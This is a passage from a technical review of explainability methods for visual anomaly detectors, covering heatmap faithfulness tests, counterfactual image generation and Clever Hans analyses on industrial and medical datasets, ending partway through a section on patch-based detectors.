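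A map of locations also doesn't show which property was unusual there. If the rim of a bottle is bright, the cause could be a chip, a reflection or a compression artifact. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026), in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, tried to separate such causes in PatchCore. They took the difference between each patch and its nearest normal patch and split it into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active features out of many. A multimodal language model, which processes both images and text, used examples of each feature to label it as an anomaly, a distractor or uncertain. Suppressing the distractors and amplifying the anomalies raised the average image-level AUROC over 40 product categories from 87.2% to 88.6%. The gain is small, but it suggests that some of the variation within a single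 bright patch is harmless, which the map alone would not show.

### What a post-hoc heatmap adds, and what it depends on

A post-hoc heatmap can explain a score in finer detail than a built-in map, down to single pixels and, in the later work by Kauffmann and colleagues, spatial frequencies. The two approaches can also be combined, since LRP could start from one cell of FCDD's map instead of the whole score and show which pixels in the receptive field raised that cell's value.

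A heatmap computed afterwards depends on the method's rules, and researchers don't always agree on how to read it. In *Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation*, Silva-Rodríguez, Naranjo and Dolz (2022) examined Grad-CAM, which averages a network's activation maps using gradients as weights, and its earlier use on variational autoencoders, a kind of autoencoder whose code follows a probability distribution. In one earlier paper, researchers argued that anomalies produce larger gradients and therefore bright regions. In another, researchers argued that the network responds only to patterns it has learned, so they inverted the heatmap and treated dark regions as anomalous.

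On brain scans with tumours, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that the anomalies were brighter. The method that inverts the heatmap scored 0.06 for localization and the method that reads it directly scored 0.31, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The methods were also trained differently, so the inversion may not explain the entire gap.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps also had a correlation of 0.98 with a plain average of the activations, which is more worrying. The gradients, which are supposed to connect the heatmap to the network's output, did little more than change its scale. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues dropped the gradients and trained the network to spread its activation evenly over healthy brains. Thresholding the activations directly then scored 0.85. This makes the heatmap close to a built-in anomaly map, since the activations themselves now mark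 the lesions.

A heatmap can look sensible even when it depends very little on what the network has learned. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recounts a 2018 finding that some methods give similar heatmaps for a trained network and for one with random weights, which raised the suspicion that these methods mainly trace contours. Such a heatmap could look right for a defect with a sharp outline without explaining anything.

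The built-in map is the safer guide to which regions make up the score, provided the score is a sum of region scores and the engineer looks at those scores before smoothing. Anything finer than a region requires a post-hoc method, and its heatmap should pass a test before anyone relies on it.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the score depends on, and plausible if it marks what a person would expect, such as the defect. Comparing a map with defect masks measures plausibility. A detector with a Clever Hans effect can have a faithful map that is implausible, like FCDD's map of the watermark.

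The usual tests of faithfulness change the image and measure the effect on the score. The deletion test summarizes pixel-flipping as the area under the curve of scores, which should be small. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so the area should be large. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes both tests in their original form, where deletion sets pixels to zero. These tests suit classifiers, but for an anomaly detector a patch of zeros is itself an anomaly. The remedy used for the one-class SVM works only because that detector compares raw pixels.

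*From Vision to Sound* (2025) ran into this problem when applying PatchCore and other image detectors to spectrograms, which are pictures of sound over time and frequency. The test recordings were normal sounds with an anomalous sound mixed in, so the anomaly's location was known. PatchCore located the anomalies well, but the anomaly maps got quite low faithfulness scores. The paper attributes this to the detectors' sensitivity to any change, including those the test makes. A gentler version of the test had the same problem. The low scores are therefore poor evidence against the maps.

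A better test replaces the marked region with something normal. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) fills it with the detector's reconstruction and measures how much the reconstruction error changes. This produces fewer artificial anomalies, but it favours maps of the residual, because the replacement removes exactly the difference those maps display. *Deciding Without Pointing* (2026) covers regions with blocks from normal images of the same product. This method doesn't depend on the detector's reconstruction, but a visible seam around the block could raise the score.

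Deleting pixels usually moves the score a little, whatever replaces them, so the test needs a control. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which covers detectors of AI-generated pictures, strictly requires that deleting what the map marks move the score more than deleting what the best trivial alternative marks, by a statistically significant margin. One of its trivial alternatives is a random map. Such controls can show that a map is only half informative. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses heatmaps to explain the distance between two images in a feature space, and deep one-class models also compute their scores from distances in a feature space. When a bee was compared with a fly, deleting the least fly-like pixels first shortened the distance considerably, but deleting the most fly-like pixels first had little more effect than deleting pixels at random.

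The most elaborate of these tests uses surveillance video. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) examined detectors trained on videos labelled as normal or anomalous, so these are not one-class detectors either. One model summarizes a video's features as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, for example police officers who arrest and restrain someone. They delete part of the graph, a second model regenerates the features from the rest, and the unchanged detector scores the result.

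On a dataset of crime footage, deleting the chains that lead to an outcome lowered the AUROC of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 points. Deleting the same number of random nodes changed the AUROC by at most 1.5 points, although it shifted the features by about the same amount. The detectors therefore seem to have responded to which nodes were deleted, not just to how much the features shifted.

This result depends heavily on how D'Amicantonio and Bondarev trained their models. They trained the graph model so that deleting outcome chains would matter. Without this objective, the two kinds of deletion had almost the same effect. When they gave the second model a similar objective, random deletion lowered one detector's performance by 42 points, while deleting the outcome chains didn't lower it. The test also can't detect reliance on the background. Deleting background nodes had almost no effect,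 but D'Amicantonio and Bondarev point out that training had made those nodes irrelevant to the regenerated features, whatever the detector relied on.

Some papers call an explanation "faithful" when it matches the true label, rather than when it reflects how the detector reached its decision. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) presents a detector that explains whether an anomaly is structural, like a scratch, or logical, like a missing part. The paper calls the explanations largely faithful because they match the true type for 73.8% of anomalies. But the explanations reuse the scores that the detector uses to decide. If they report those scores correctly, the detector responded to the wrong kind of evidence in the remaining 26.2% of cases, and the explanations are useful because they reveal this.

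### Explanations in words

Multimodal language models can now describe a defect in a sentence, including which property was unusual. That sentence may be unrelated to the anomaly score, depending on how the model produces each. *IADGPT* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) computes the score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's answer, and the anomaly map from the attention between the image and words such as "defect". The explanation is ordinary generated text. All three come from the same network, but Zhao and colleagues evaluate the text by its similarity to reference answers, which can't show whether it matches the score.

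In *IAD-R1*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) have the model write out its reasoning before the verdict, so the text can at least influence the decision. One of the training rewards is for consistency between reasoning and answer, but it only checks whether the output has the required sections in the required order. A model would receive this reward in full even if it reasoned that a surface was flawless, then named a defect location and type and answered that the part was defective. Other rewards check the verdict, location and type against the labels.

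The training texts can widen the gap. For *MMR-AD* (2026), a large dataset of this kind, a language model wrote the explanations after being told the defect's location and type. A detector trained on them learns what a good description looks like, not how to report why it reached its own verdict.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, checked 11,586 explanations from 11 models against the known defect types and locations. For the correctness of their claims, models built for anomaly detection scored 0.50 out of 1 and general-purpose models scored 0.44, a difference that was not statistically significant. AnomalyGPT scored highest, largely because it used template sentences that rarely contain a checkable detail, and it often reported anomalies that weren't there. Wang and colleagues call this correctness measure faithfulness, but *Deciding Without Pointing* classifies it as plausibility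 because it compares the text with the defect and not with the model's anomaly score.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev compared a video model's text explanations with its anomaly scores. They gave the model, Holmes-VAU, a robbery video, then repeated the request with an instruction to ignore one of the people. The explanation changed, although it still mentioned that person, and the anomaly score stayed almost the same. The model computes its captions and scores in separate branches, so they need not agree. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev name one exception among video models, VERA, which learns a set of questions about the scene and uses them to compute the score it reports.

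## What would have to change for the detector to call this image normal?

A counterfactual is a changed version of an image, as close to the original as possible, that the detector scores as normal. Comparing the two images shows which changes are enough to bring the score down. Unlike a heatmap, the comparison also shows the direction of those changes, such as whether a bottle's rim would have to be darker or lighter. An engineer can run the detector on a counterfactual to check that it scores as normal, whereas a written explanation can be unrelated to the anomaly score.

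### The nearest normal image

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A typical case, from the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), is a loan applicant who learns that an income $10,000 higher would have got her the loan. For an anomaly detector with score s and threshold τ, finding the counterfactual x′ of an image x is an optimization problem:

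minimize d(x, x′), subject to s(x′) < τ and x′ looking like real data

Here d measures the size of the change.

Suppose the score is the squared distance to a single prototype and the threshold is 1. A part deviates from the prototype by 3 along a defect feature, such as crack length, and by 4 along an artifact feature, such as a colour cast. Its distance is √(9 + 16) = 5, so its score is 25. The normal region is a circle of radius 1 around the prototype, and the shortest way into it is a straight line of length 4 towards the centre. This reduces both deviations by 80%, the crack by 2.4 and the colour cast by 3.2. The colour cast needs the larger change because it contributes more to the score (16 of the 25). Repairing only the crack would lower the score to 16, so the production line would still reject the part because of its colour, even though the defect is gone.

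This counterfactual keeps a fifth of each deviation. If the detector compares raw pixels, the resulting image shows a faint, see-through crack, which no real part has.

Dropping the realism condition is a bigger problem with a deep network, because the nearest image the detector calls normal is then often the original plus noise too faint for people to see, called an adversarial example. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that finding an adversarial example and finding a counterfactual are formally the same problem, since both look for the smallest change that produces a given output.

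A search for the smallest change that makes the image normal finds noise rather than a repair because images have so many pixels. Changing each of the 150,000 or so numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255, is invisible, but if every change lowers the score slightly, the total effect can be large. The Euclidean length of this change is √150,000, or about 390. Painting over a scratch of 400 pixels by changing its 1,200 numbers by 100 each has a length of about 3,460, so by this measure the noisy image is about nine times closer to the original than the repaired one.

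If d adds up the absolute changes instead, the repair is the smaller change, at 120,000 compared with 150,000 for the noise. Wachter and colleagues similarly observed that most work on adversarial perturbations favours small changes to many variables over changes to a few that a person could interpret. But a better distance doesn't guarantee a realistic image, because the smallest change could still be a meaningless scatter of altered pixels.

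The realism condition is hard to apply directly because the true density is usually unknown, as *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) notes for counterfactuals in general. For images, researchers usually rely on a generative model trained to produce realistic pictures. The explanation then depends on both the detector and the generator, and it can be hard to tell which one caused a change.

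### Training a generator against the detector

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Reimagining Anomalies*, first released in 2024. It requires a detector φ whose scores lie between 0 and 1. A generator G receives an image x, a target score α and the number k of a "concept", which stands for one way of making the image normal. It returns a changed image x′ = G(x, α, k). The detector stays fixed while the generator trains on several objectives at once:

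- The score of x′ should match the target. The loss is −α log φ(x′) − (1 − α) log(1 − φ(x′)). For a target of 0, it is 0.01 if the new score is 0.01, and 2.3 if the new score is 0.9.
- The image should look real. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from training images, and the generator learns to fool it. This arrangement is a generative adversarial network (GAN).
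- If the target is the score that the image already has, the generator should return the image unchanged. The loss is ‖x − G(x, φ(x), k)‖₁, the sum of the absolute pixel differences.
- The generator should be able to undo its changes. Given x′ and the original score as the target, it should restore x, with the loss ‖x − G(x′, φ(x), k)‖₁. This discourages it from discarding details such as the pose of an animal.
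- Different concepts should lead to different changes. A third network sees the image before and after the change and guesses k, and the generator's loss is smaller when the guess is right.

None of these terms directly measures the distance between the anomaly and its counterfactual. The two reconstruction terms only encourage small changes, although their weight is large. In their 2024 version, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues set it to 100 for most datasets, compared with 10 for the concept term and 1 each for the score and realism terms.

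To produce counterfactuals, they set the target score to 0 and run the generator once per concept. Reaching 0 takes a larger change than crossing the threshold. In the crack example, the image would have to move all the way to the prototype, removing the full 3 and 4. The result is less fragile than an image just inside the threshold, which a tiny change can make anomalous again. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes earlier work that guards against this fragility by adding a constraint to the optimization.

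### How normal and how realistic the results are

Liznerski and colleagues explained three detectors. The deep one-class model trains without known anomalies. The other two use outlier exposure, meaning they also train on a large collection of unrelated images as stand-ins for anomalies. One of these is an ordinary classifier. The other, hypersphere classification (HSC), pulls normal images towards a centre and pushes the unrelated ones away.

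The experiments cover more than 80 definitions of "normal" on handwritten digits (MNIST), coloured digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, German traffic signs and ImageNet-Neighbors. The researchers built ImageNet-Neighbors themselves, with one ImageNet class as normal and the ten most similar classes as anomalies.

In one test with coloured digits, red digits and the digit one in any colour were normal. An anomaly such as a green seven could therefore become normal by turning red or by becoming a one, and the generator found both changes, each as a separate concept. FCDD's built-in map highlighted the horizontal bar of a seven but didn't identify the colour as unusual. FCDD is a separate detector, so this doesn't prove that a heatmap of the detector being explained would have missed the colour, but no map of locations could have shown that the colour was the problem.

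Two measures summarize the results. The first is the AUROC between counterfactuals and normal test images, which should be about 50% if the detector scores both alike. The second is a ratio of Fréchet inception distances (FID), which compare the features of two sets of images. Liznerski and colleagues divide the FID between counterfactuals and normal images by the FID between real anomalies and normal images. They consider 50 to 100% reasonable, because a value near 0% would suggest that the counterfactuals keep nothing of the original anomalies.

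| Dataset | AUROC, classifier | AUROC, HSC | Relative FID, classifier | Relative FID, HSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one normal digit | 72% | 81% | 43% | 68% |
| Coloured digits | 56% | 56% | 56% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, one normal class | 48% | 50% | 116% | 300% |
| Traffic signs | 50% | 49% | 110% | 95% |
| ImageNet-Neighbors | 69% | 68% | 85% | 85% |

On three of the five datasets, the detectors scored the counterfactuals much like normal images. On MNIST, many still received anomalous scores, possibly because there are few ways to draw a normal seven and the concept term requires two different ones.

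In a stricter test in the 2024 version, Liznerski and colleagues trained new detectors on counterfactuals instead of normal images. The classifier's AUROC fell from 94.3% to 90.1% on traffic signs and from 96.0% to 59.0% on CIFAR-10. Although the CIFAR-10 counterfactuals had received normal scores, they apparently lacked much of what real normal images have in common. The counterfactuals also came from the test anomalies, so the new detectors learned to treat remnants of those anomalies as normal, which may explain part of the drop.

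For ImageNet-Neighbors, Liznerski and colleagues used a diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step. Stable Diffusion first edits the anomaly according to a text prompt that names the normal class, and the trained generator then adjusts the result to the detector. With zebras as the normal class, horses and boars became zebras in roughly the same pose and setting. Because the prompt named a zebra, Stable Diffusion could have added the stripes even if only some of the changes were needed for the detector to call the image normal. These examples therefore don't establish that the detector relies on stripes.

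### Shortcuts that the counterfactuals revealed

The clearest candidate for a shortcut comes from CIFAR-10 with ships as the normal class. The counterfactuals for the classifier with outlier exposure showed ships, but those for HSC and the deep one-class model often kept the anomalous object and changed its surroundings, and the detectors still scored them as normal. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that HSC and the deep one-class model rely mainly on the background, which for ships is typically water. They note that Ding and Pang had already found detectors relying on backgrounds in this dataset.

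This is plausible, but the counterfactuals are weak evidence for it. The relative FID of 300% means that HSC's counterfactuals were three times as far from normal images as the real anomalies were, so some may be closer to adversarial examples than to pictures of objects on water. Counterfactuals for the deep one-class model sometimes just reproduce the anomaly. The 2024 version attributes this to the detector's weak performance. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 55.4%, so many anomalies already had low scores and the generator could leave them mostly unchanged. A more direct test would put the same object on different backgrounds and compare the scores.

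In a second experiment, Liznerski and colleagues deliberately created a biased detector. Red digits and ones were normal again, but the classifier learned to separate them from blue anomalies only. Its AUROC on anomalies of all colours was 75%, compared with 98% for the classifier with outlier exposure. The counterfactuals showed normal digits for a blue zero but not for a yellow eight, so the classifier seems to have learned that blue is abnormal. The drop in AUROC had already revealed a problem, and the counterfactuals helped to identify it. However, like FCDD in the horse experiment, this classifier learned its shortcut from labelled anomalies.

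Liznerski and colleagues also produced counterfactuals for MVTec AD, which looked like intact products. They consider these correct but not very informative, because they think a defect detector is less opaque. That seems too optimistic, since the autoencoder's score for a contaminated bottle came mostly from the outer part of the glass.

### Repairing only what the detector marks

Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024) developed a method for industrial images in *AR-Pro*. It applies to detectors whose score is a sum of scores for individual pixels or other features, plus an optional extra term. First, it marks every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold, set so that 90% of the scores in training fall below it. A diffusion model trained on normal images then fills in the marked region, while the method keeps copying the rest from the original. At each step, it also nudges the image towards four goals:

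- a lower total score
- little change outside the marked region
- no higher score inside the region
- no markedly higher score outside it

They tested this with the detector FastFlow on MVTec AD and on VisA, a dataset with 12 product categories, and compared the method with a diffusion model without this guidance. The unguided model often changed parts of the image unrelated to the defect. It reversed the orientation of one circuit board and left out the label "FC-75" on another. For the first type of board, guidance reduced the average change outside the marked region from 326 to 8. Much of this reduction probably occurs because the method copies those pixels from the original.

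The score alone would not have revealed the unwanted changes. All unguided repairs of that board type counted as normal, compared with 96% of the guided ones. A low score means that the detector considers an image normal, but the image may no longer show the same part.

Because the repair changes only marked pixels, it can also miss some artifacts. If the detector's map marks the image border, the repair changes the border and exposes the artifact. But if wood grain adds a little to every pixel's score without pushing any pixel over the threshold, the repair leaves the grain unchanged, even if the grain accounts for most of the total score.

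### Why a healthy version of a scan answers a different question

Medical researchers often generate a healthy version of a patient's scan to see what is abnormal about the original. Some also call this version a counterfactual, but it can be generated without using a detector's score. A generative model that has learned what healthy scans look like would produce the same healthy version whichever detector had flagged the scan.

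Suppose a detector flags a scan of a brain with a tumour only because the scanner made the image unusually bright. The detector's counterfactual would be a darker scan with the tumour still in it. A healthy version of the scan would remove the tumour and might keep the brightness. Showing the healthy version next to the anomaly score would suggest that the detector had found the tumour, which would hide the Clever Hans effect.

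What counts as healthy depends on the training data. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) describes a model trained on brain scans from five collections, three of which include older people with atrophy or white matter hyperintensities, bright spots in the brain's white matter. The researchers treated all the scans as approximately healthy because they showed no larger lesions, such as tumours or strokes. They then added artificial lesions and trained the model to turn the altered scans back into the originals. This training doesn't teach the model to remove atrophy, so its output can't show whether a detector responds to atrophy.

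Researchers usually evaluate such models by how well the difference between the scan and its healthy version matches a lesion mask. *Conditional diffusion models for guided anomaly detection in brain images* (2025) reports several measures, which can rank models differently. On brain scans with artificial lesions, a variational autoencoder overlapped the masks better than a latent diffusion model (a Dice score of 0.26 compared with 0.16, where 1 is perfect), but its false-positive rate was higher (0.33 compared with 0.05). These measures test how well the generator finds lesions, so they don't show what a separate detector bases its scores on.

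Other diffusion methods for medical images do involve a model's decision. Liznerski and colleagues mention several in which a classifier guides the diffusion model or the training data includes labelled examples of disease. The output of these methods can reflect what a supervised model has learned about disease, but it doesn't explain a detector trained only on normal scans.

The distinction is less sharp when the detector computes its score from the healthy version, for example from the residual. The generator is then part of the detector, and the differences it produces contribute to the score. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues, 2026) describes such a detector for quality control before radiotherapy, where image artifacts are among the anomalies it should find. The detector uses a transformer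 instead of a diffusion model. It converts the scan into a grid of tokens, hides some of them and predicts replacements to produce a "healed" scan.

The healed scan accounts for only part of the score, which counts the pixels marked in either of two maps. One map shows where the healed scan differs from the original, and the other shows where the transformer assigned the original tokens a low probability. A region can therefore raise the score even if it looks the same in the healed scan. The AUROC was 0.95 for real anomalies in pelvic scans and 0.81 for brain scans. However, at the threshold Kadhim and colleagues examined, the detector missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a gel that doctors inject next to the rectum, possibly because the gel resembles normal variation.

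### Unnecessary changes and competing answers

A counterfactual with a low score shows that its changes were enough when made together, but some of them may have been unnecessary. In one example with coloured digits, the generator changed both the shape and the colour when either would have been enough. Liznerski and colleagues attribute this to training that converged to an imperfect solution.

An engineer can look for unnecessary changes by reversing them one at a time. If the score stays below the threshold, the reversed change was unnecessary. In the example with the crack, restoring the full colour cast raises the counterfactual's score from 1 to about 16, and restoring the full crack raises it to about 10, so both changes were needed. This is harder with real images because changes can overlap.

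Several normal images may also be equally close to the input. For example, suppose a detector measures the squared distance to the nearest of two prototypes, (0, 0) and (4, 0), with a threshold of 1. The input (2, 3) is equally far from both, so it has two nearest counterfactuals. One lowers feature 1 by about 1.4 and the other raises it by the same amount, so an engineer who saw only one would draw the wrong conclusion about which direction matters. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) notes that it isn't clear which one to select.

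Showing several counterfactuals helps, but the concepts in *Reimagining Anomalies* don't guarantee a complete list of the changes that would make an image normal to the detector. Liznerski and colleagues fixed the number of concepts at two in the 2024 version, and the concept term rewards any recognizable difference between them, whether or not it matters to the detector. With a single normal class on CIFAR-10, the two concepts differed mainly in the background.

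## Do industrial detectors look at the defect?

Industrial benchmarks come with defect masks, which everyday photo datasets such as CIFAR-10 lack. In their 2020 paper on the Clever Hans effect, Kauffmann and colleagues used such masks to check what three detectors based their scores on.

### The 2020 experiment

They used two datasets, MNIST-C and MVTec AD. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits that a program has altered in 15 ways, for instance by blurring them or drawing a dotted line across them. The unaltered digits count as normal and the altered ones as anomalous. Because a program made the changes, the changed pixels are known.

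On each dataset they trained an autoencoder, a deep one-class model and KDE on raw pixels. They tuned the deep model's last layer for the best AUROC on a validation set that included some anomalies, so it wasn't strictly one-class. On MVTec AD, the deep model had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 15 categories and averaged 88%, compared with 64% for KDE and 63% for the autoencoder.

To find detectors that were right for the wrong reason, Kauffmann and colleagues computed a Clever Hans score for each category:

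Clever Hans score = AUROC − cosine similarity between heatmap and defect mask

The heatmap comes from LRP, with negative relevance set to zero. The cosine similarity between the heatmap and the mask, each treated as a list of numbers, is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they are proportional. A detector that ranks every image correctly but whose heatmaps never overlap the defect has a Clever Hans score of 100%.

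The table lists the three highest scores for each detector on MVTec AD. The last column follows by subtraction.

| Detector | Category | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| KDE | Grid | 71.7 | 61.4 | 10.3 |
| KDE | Zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
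| Autoencoder | Wood | 88.5 | 64.8 | 23.7 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
| Deep one-class | Zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |

Kauffmann and colleagues then looked at single images from these categories. On a plank with small holes, KDE's heatmap showed mostly the stripes of the grain, which obscured the holes. For the contaminated bottle described earlier, the autoencoder's score came mostly from the rim. On a zipper that had come open, the deep model's heatmap mostly marked the edge where the fabric meets the white background.

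The digits gave similar results. One alteration reduces a digit to its outline, so the inside of each stroke turns from white to black. The autoencoder detected this with an AUROC of 100%, but its heatmap marked only the contours and left out the inside.

These heatmaps are single examples from categories chosen for their high Clever Hans scores. They show where a score came from, but not what raised it above the scores of normal images. The zipper case would be easy to test by shifting a good zipper against its background and recomputing the score, but the paper's evidence consists of heatmaps.

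### What a high Clever Hans score can mean

Suppose a defect mask covers 100 pixels, and the heatmap assigns equal relevance to four of them and none to any other pixel. The cosine similarity is 4/(√4 · √100) = 0.2. If the detector also ranks every image correctly, its Clever Hans score is 0.8, or 80 on the percentage scale. That is higher than any value in the table, even though all of the relevance is on the defect.

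Such a heatmap is plausible. A detector may recognize a scratch from its sharpest part alone, whereas the person who drew the mask filled in the whole scratch. LRP heatmaps of deep networks also tend to be patchy, which may partly explain why the deep model has the highest Clever Hans scores.

Cosine similarity alone can't show whether a heatmap misses part of the defect or extends beyond it. The value is 0.32 for a heatmap that evenly covers a tenth of the defect and nothing else, and also for one that evenly covers the whole defect plus nine times as much area elsewhere. KDE's value for wood is also 0.32, and only the pictures show that this is the second case.

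Weak detectors can also have high Clever Hans scores. Random guessing has an AUROC of 50%, so it gets a score of 50 if its heatmaps miss the defect. KDE scores 53.7 on zippers, but its AUROC is 61.4%, so it makes few correct predictions that could be right for the wrong reason.

A low score isn't reassuring either. If a defect fills half the image, a uniform heatmap has a cosine similarity of 0.71, so a perfect detector with that heatmap gets a Clever Hans score of only 29. The score is useful for deciding which categories to inspect first, but it can't prove whether a detector relies on the wrong features.

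### Is the model to blame, or the data?

When a classifier is a Clever Hans, the cause is usually in the training data, like the watermark on the horse pictures. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that for anomaly detectors the cause is mostly the structure of the model. If so, adding more images of normal items would not help much. In their experiment, the three detectors were given the same images but made errors in different places, which is also why the researchers proposed averaging the detectors.

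For KDE, the argument starts from a property of high-dimensional spaces: the distances from a new point to randomly chosen data points become almost equal. Let dⱼ = ‖x − xⱼ‖² be the squared distance to training image j, let d̄ be the average of these distances, and let εⱼ = dⱼ − d̄ be the deviation from it. The KDE score becomes

s(x) = −log [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−γdⱼ) ] = γd̄ − log [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−γεⱼ) ]

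If every γεⱼ is close to zero, exp(−γεⱼ) is approximately 1 − γεⱼ. The deviations add up to zero, so the last term vanishes and s(x) ≈ γd̄. The average squared distance to a set of points equals the squared distance to their mean μ plus a constant, which gives

s(x) ≈ γ‖x − μ‖² + constant

KDE therefore in effect compares each image with the average training image. Averaging many planks blurs out the grain, so all the grain in a new plank counts as deviation. Suppose grain makes each of 150,000 numbers in an image differ from the average by 20, and a hole makes 1,200 numbers differ by 100. The grain contributes 60 million to the squared distance and the hole 12 million, for a total of 72 million. A good plank with 10% stronger grain and no hole gets slightly more, 72.6 million.

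However, the derivation of this approximation needs γεⱼ to be small in absolute terms, which does not follow from distances concentrating relative to their average. Suppose two training images are at squared distances 1,000 and 1,010. With γ = 0.001, both count about equally and the approximation holds. With γ = 1, the nearer one counts about 22,000 times as much, and KDE behaves like a nearest-neighbour detector.

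Kauffmann and colleagues chose γ to make held-out normal images as likely as possible, which favours the second case. For an image of D numbers whose nearest training image is at squared distance d, the best γ is roughly D/(2d). If D = 150,000, γd is about 75,000, and a training image 1% farther away than the nearest one has almost no influence.

The conclusion about wood still holds. No two planks have the same grain, so the difference between a plank and its nearest neighbour contains the grain of both. If the patterns are unrelated and equally strong, grain contributes roughly twice as much to this difference as to the distance from the mean. KDE on raw pixels cannot learn that the exact position of a stripe doesn't matter, whichever γ applies.

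The autoencoder's weakness is that it may rebuild a large stain more easily than the fine normal pattern on the rim of a bottle.

The deep model has the opposite problem from KDE because its features leave out information about the image. A network for recognizing objects should give the same answer when the lighting or position changes slightly, and its layers achieve this partly by discarding some of their input. For example, a max-pooling unit that receives 5, 2, 1 and 0 outputs 5, and it still outputs 5 if a defect raises the 2 to 4.

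The number of features also limits which changes a detector can pick up. VGG-16 turns an image of 150,528 numbers into 4,096 features, so around any given image there are at least 146,432 independent directions in which a small enough change leaves every feature unchanged. Most of these directions would look like noise, and the count doesn't show that any real defect lies along them. But if the features respond only weakly to an open zipper, the rest of the score comes from whatever else they respond to, and the fabric edge is a likely source.

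Newer measurements in *FATE* (Wang, 2026) support this part of the argument. In the 24-layer version of DINOv2, a large vision network trained on unlabeled images, the difference between defective and normal patches shrank over the last three layers. Wang's detector predicts one layer's features from another's and uses the error as the anomaly score. Making it predict layers that respond poorly to defects lowered the average image-level AUROC over four product categories from 99.0% to 93.9%.

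### Borders, dust and contamination in patch detectors

Current detectors largely avoid KDE's problem with grain. PatchCore and its successors compare small patches, so a patch of grain only has to resemble some stored patch of grain, from any position on any plank. This greatly improves detection but makes the score depend on very few patches.

PatchCore takes its score from one patch. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* uses a version with 784 patches. In a 28 × 28 grid, 108 of those lie along the image border. AnomalyDINO, which stores DINOv2 features, is a little more robust because it averages the scores of the most anomalous 1% of patches, but that is only about ten patches for a 448 × 448 pixel image.

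In *AnomalyDINO*, Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues (2024) gave their detector a single normal picture of capsules from the VisA dataset and tested it on a picture with a defective capsule. The detector would have classified the picture correctly, "but for the wrong reason", because the highest scores came from contamination in the background. This is only one example, and a single reference image doesn't capture how much backgrounds vary, but the effect is the same as in 2020, even though the features are much better.

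In another example from Damm and colleagues, the error came partly from the training data. The only reference image showed a capsule turned so that its printed text was hidden, and the detector marked the text on a good capsule as anomalous. Damm and colleagues report that performance depends much less on which reference images are chosen when there are more of them.

Even a large memory bank can have gaps. *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark of battery electrodes, attributes some false positives to normal patterns that are common in the training images but underrepresented in the bank. PatchCore's thinning keeps patches that are far apart, so a tight cluster of many similar patches may end up with few entries. *LIBAD* addresses this by accounting for patch density when thinning.

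Dust is harder to deal with because it often sits on the product itself. *HLGFA* (2026), which compares features of the same image at high and low resolution, describes hairs, stains and contamination on good products that cause strong activations and false positives. It adds random dots and stripes to the normal training images so that the detector learns to tolerate such marks, but the detector may also learn to tolerate thin scratches. *HLGFA* also lists cracks among the harmless irregularities, although in many products a crack is a defect the detector should find.

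How often such things set off an alarm depends on the threshold. Deng (2026) measured this in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, using ISP-AD, a collection of real production defects recorded with three optical methods. Deng chose each threshold from 150 normal images so that, with at least 95% confidence, no more than 10% of normal images would exceed it. The average false-alarm rates on other normal images were between 4.8% and 6.8%.

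The test ran three detectors on 120 images with small point defects, using three random splits of the normal images. The results for ASM, an optical method, are the most informative. Each of its 41 defective images counts three times, once per split, and the AUROC also includes other types of anomaly.

| Detector on ASM images | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Defective images that raised an alarm | Alarms that touched the defect |
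|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 86.0% | 6.8% | 43 of 123 | 3 of 43 |
| DINOv2 patch memory | 94.2% | 5.3% | 87 of 123 | 47 of 87 |
| PaDiM | 80.2% | 4.8% | 11 of 123 | 0 of 11 |

PaDiM fits a Gaussian distribution to the features at each image position. Deng counted an alarm as touching the defect if any patch that set the score overlapped the defect mask, after widening the mask by one patch. The DINOv2 and PaDiM detectors use the top 1% of patches, so they have more chances to touch the defect than PatchCore, which uses a single patch.

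PatchCore's 40 alarms away from the defect are too many to be ordinary false alarms, since 123 normal images would have produced about eight. The defective images may show damage that nobody marked, or the defective parts may have been recorded differently. The defect itself could also raise the score of a patch some distance away, because a patch's features depend on its surroundings. The overlap counts don't show which explanation is right.

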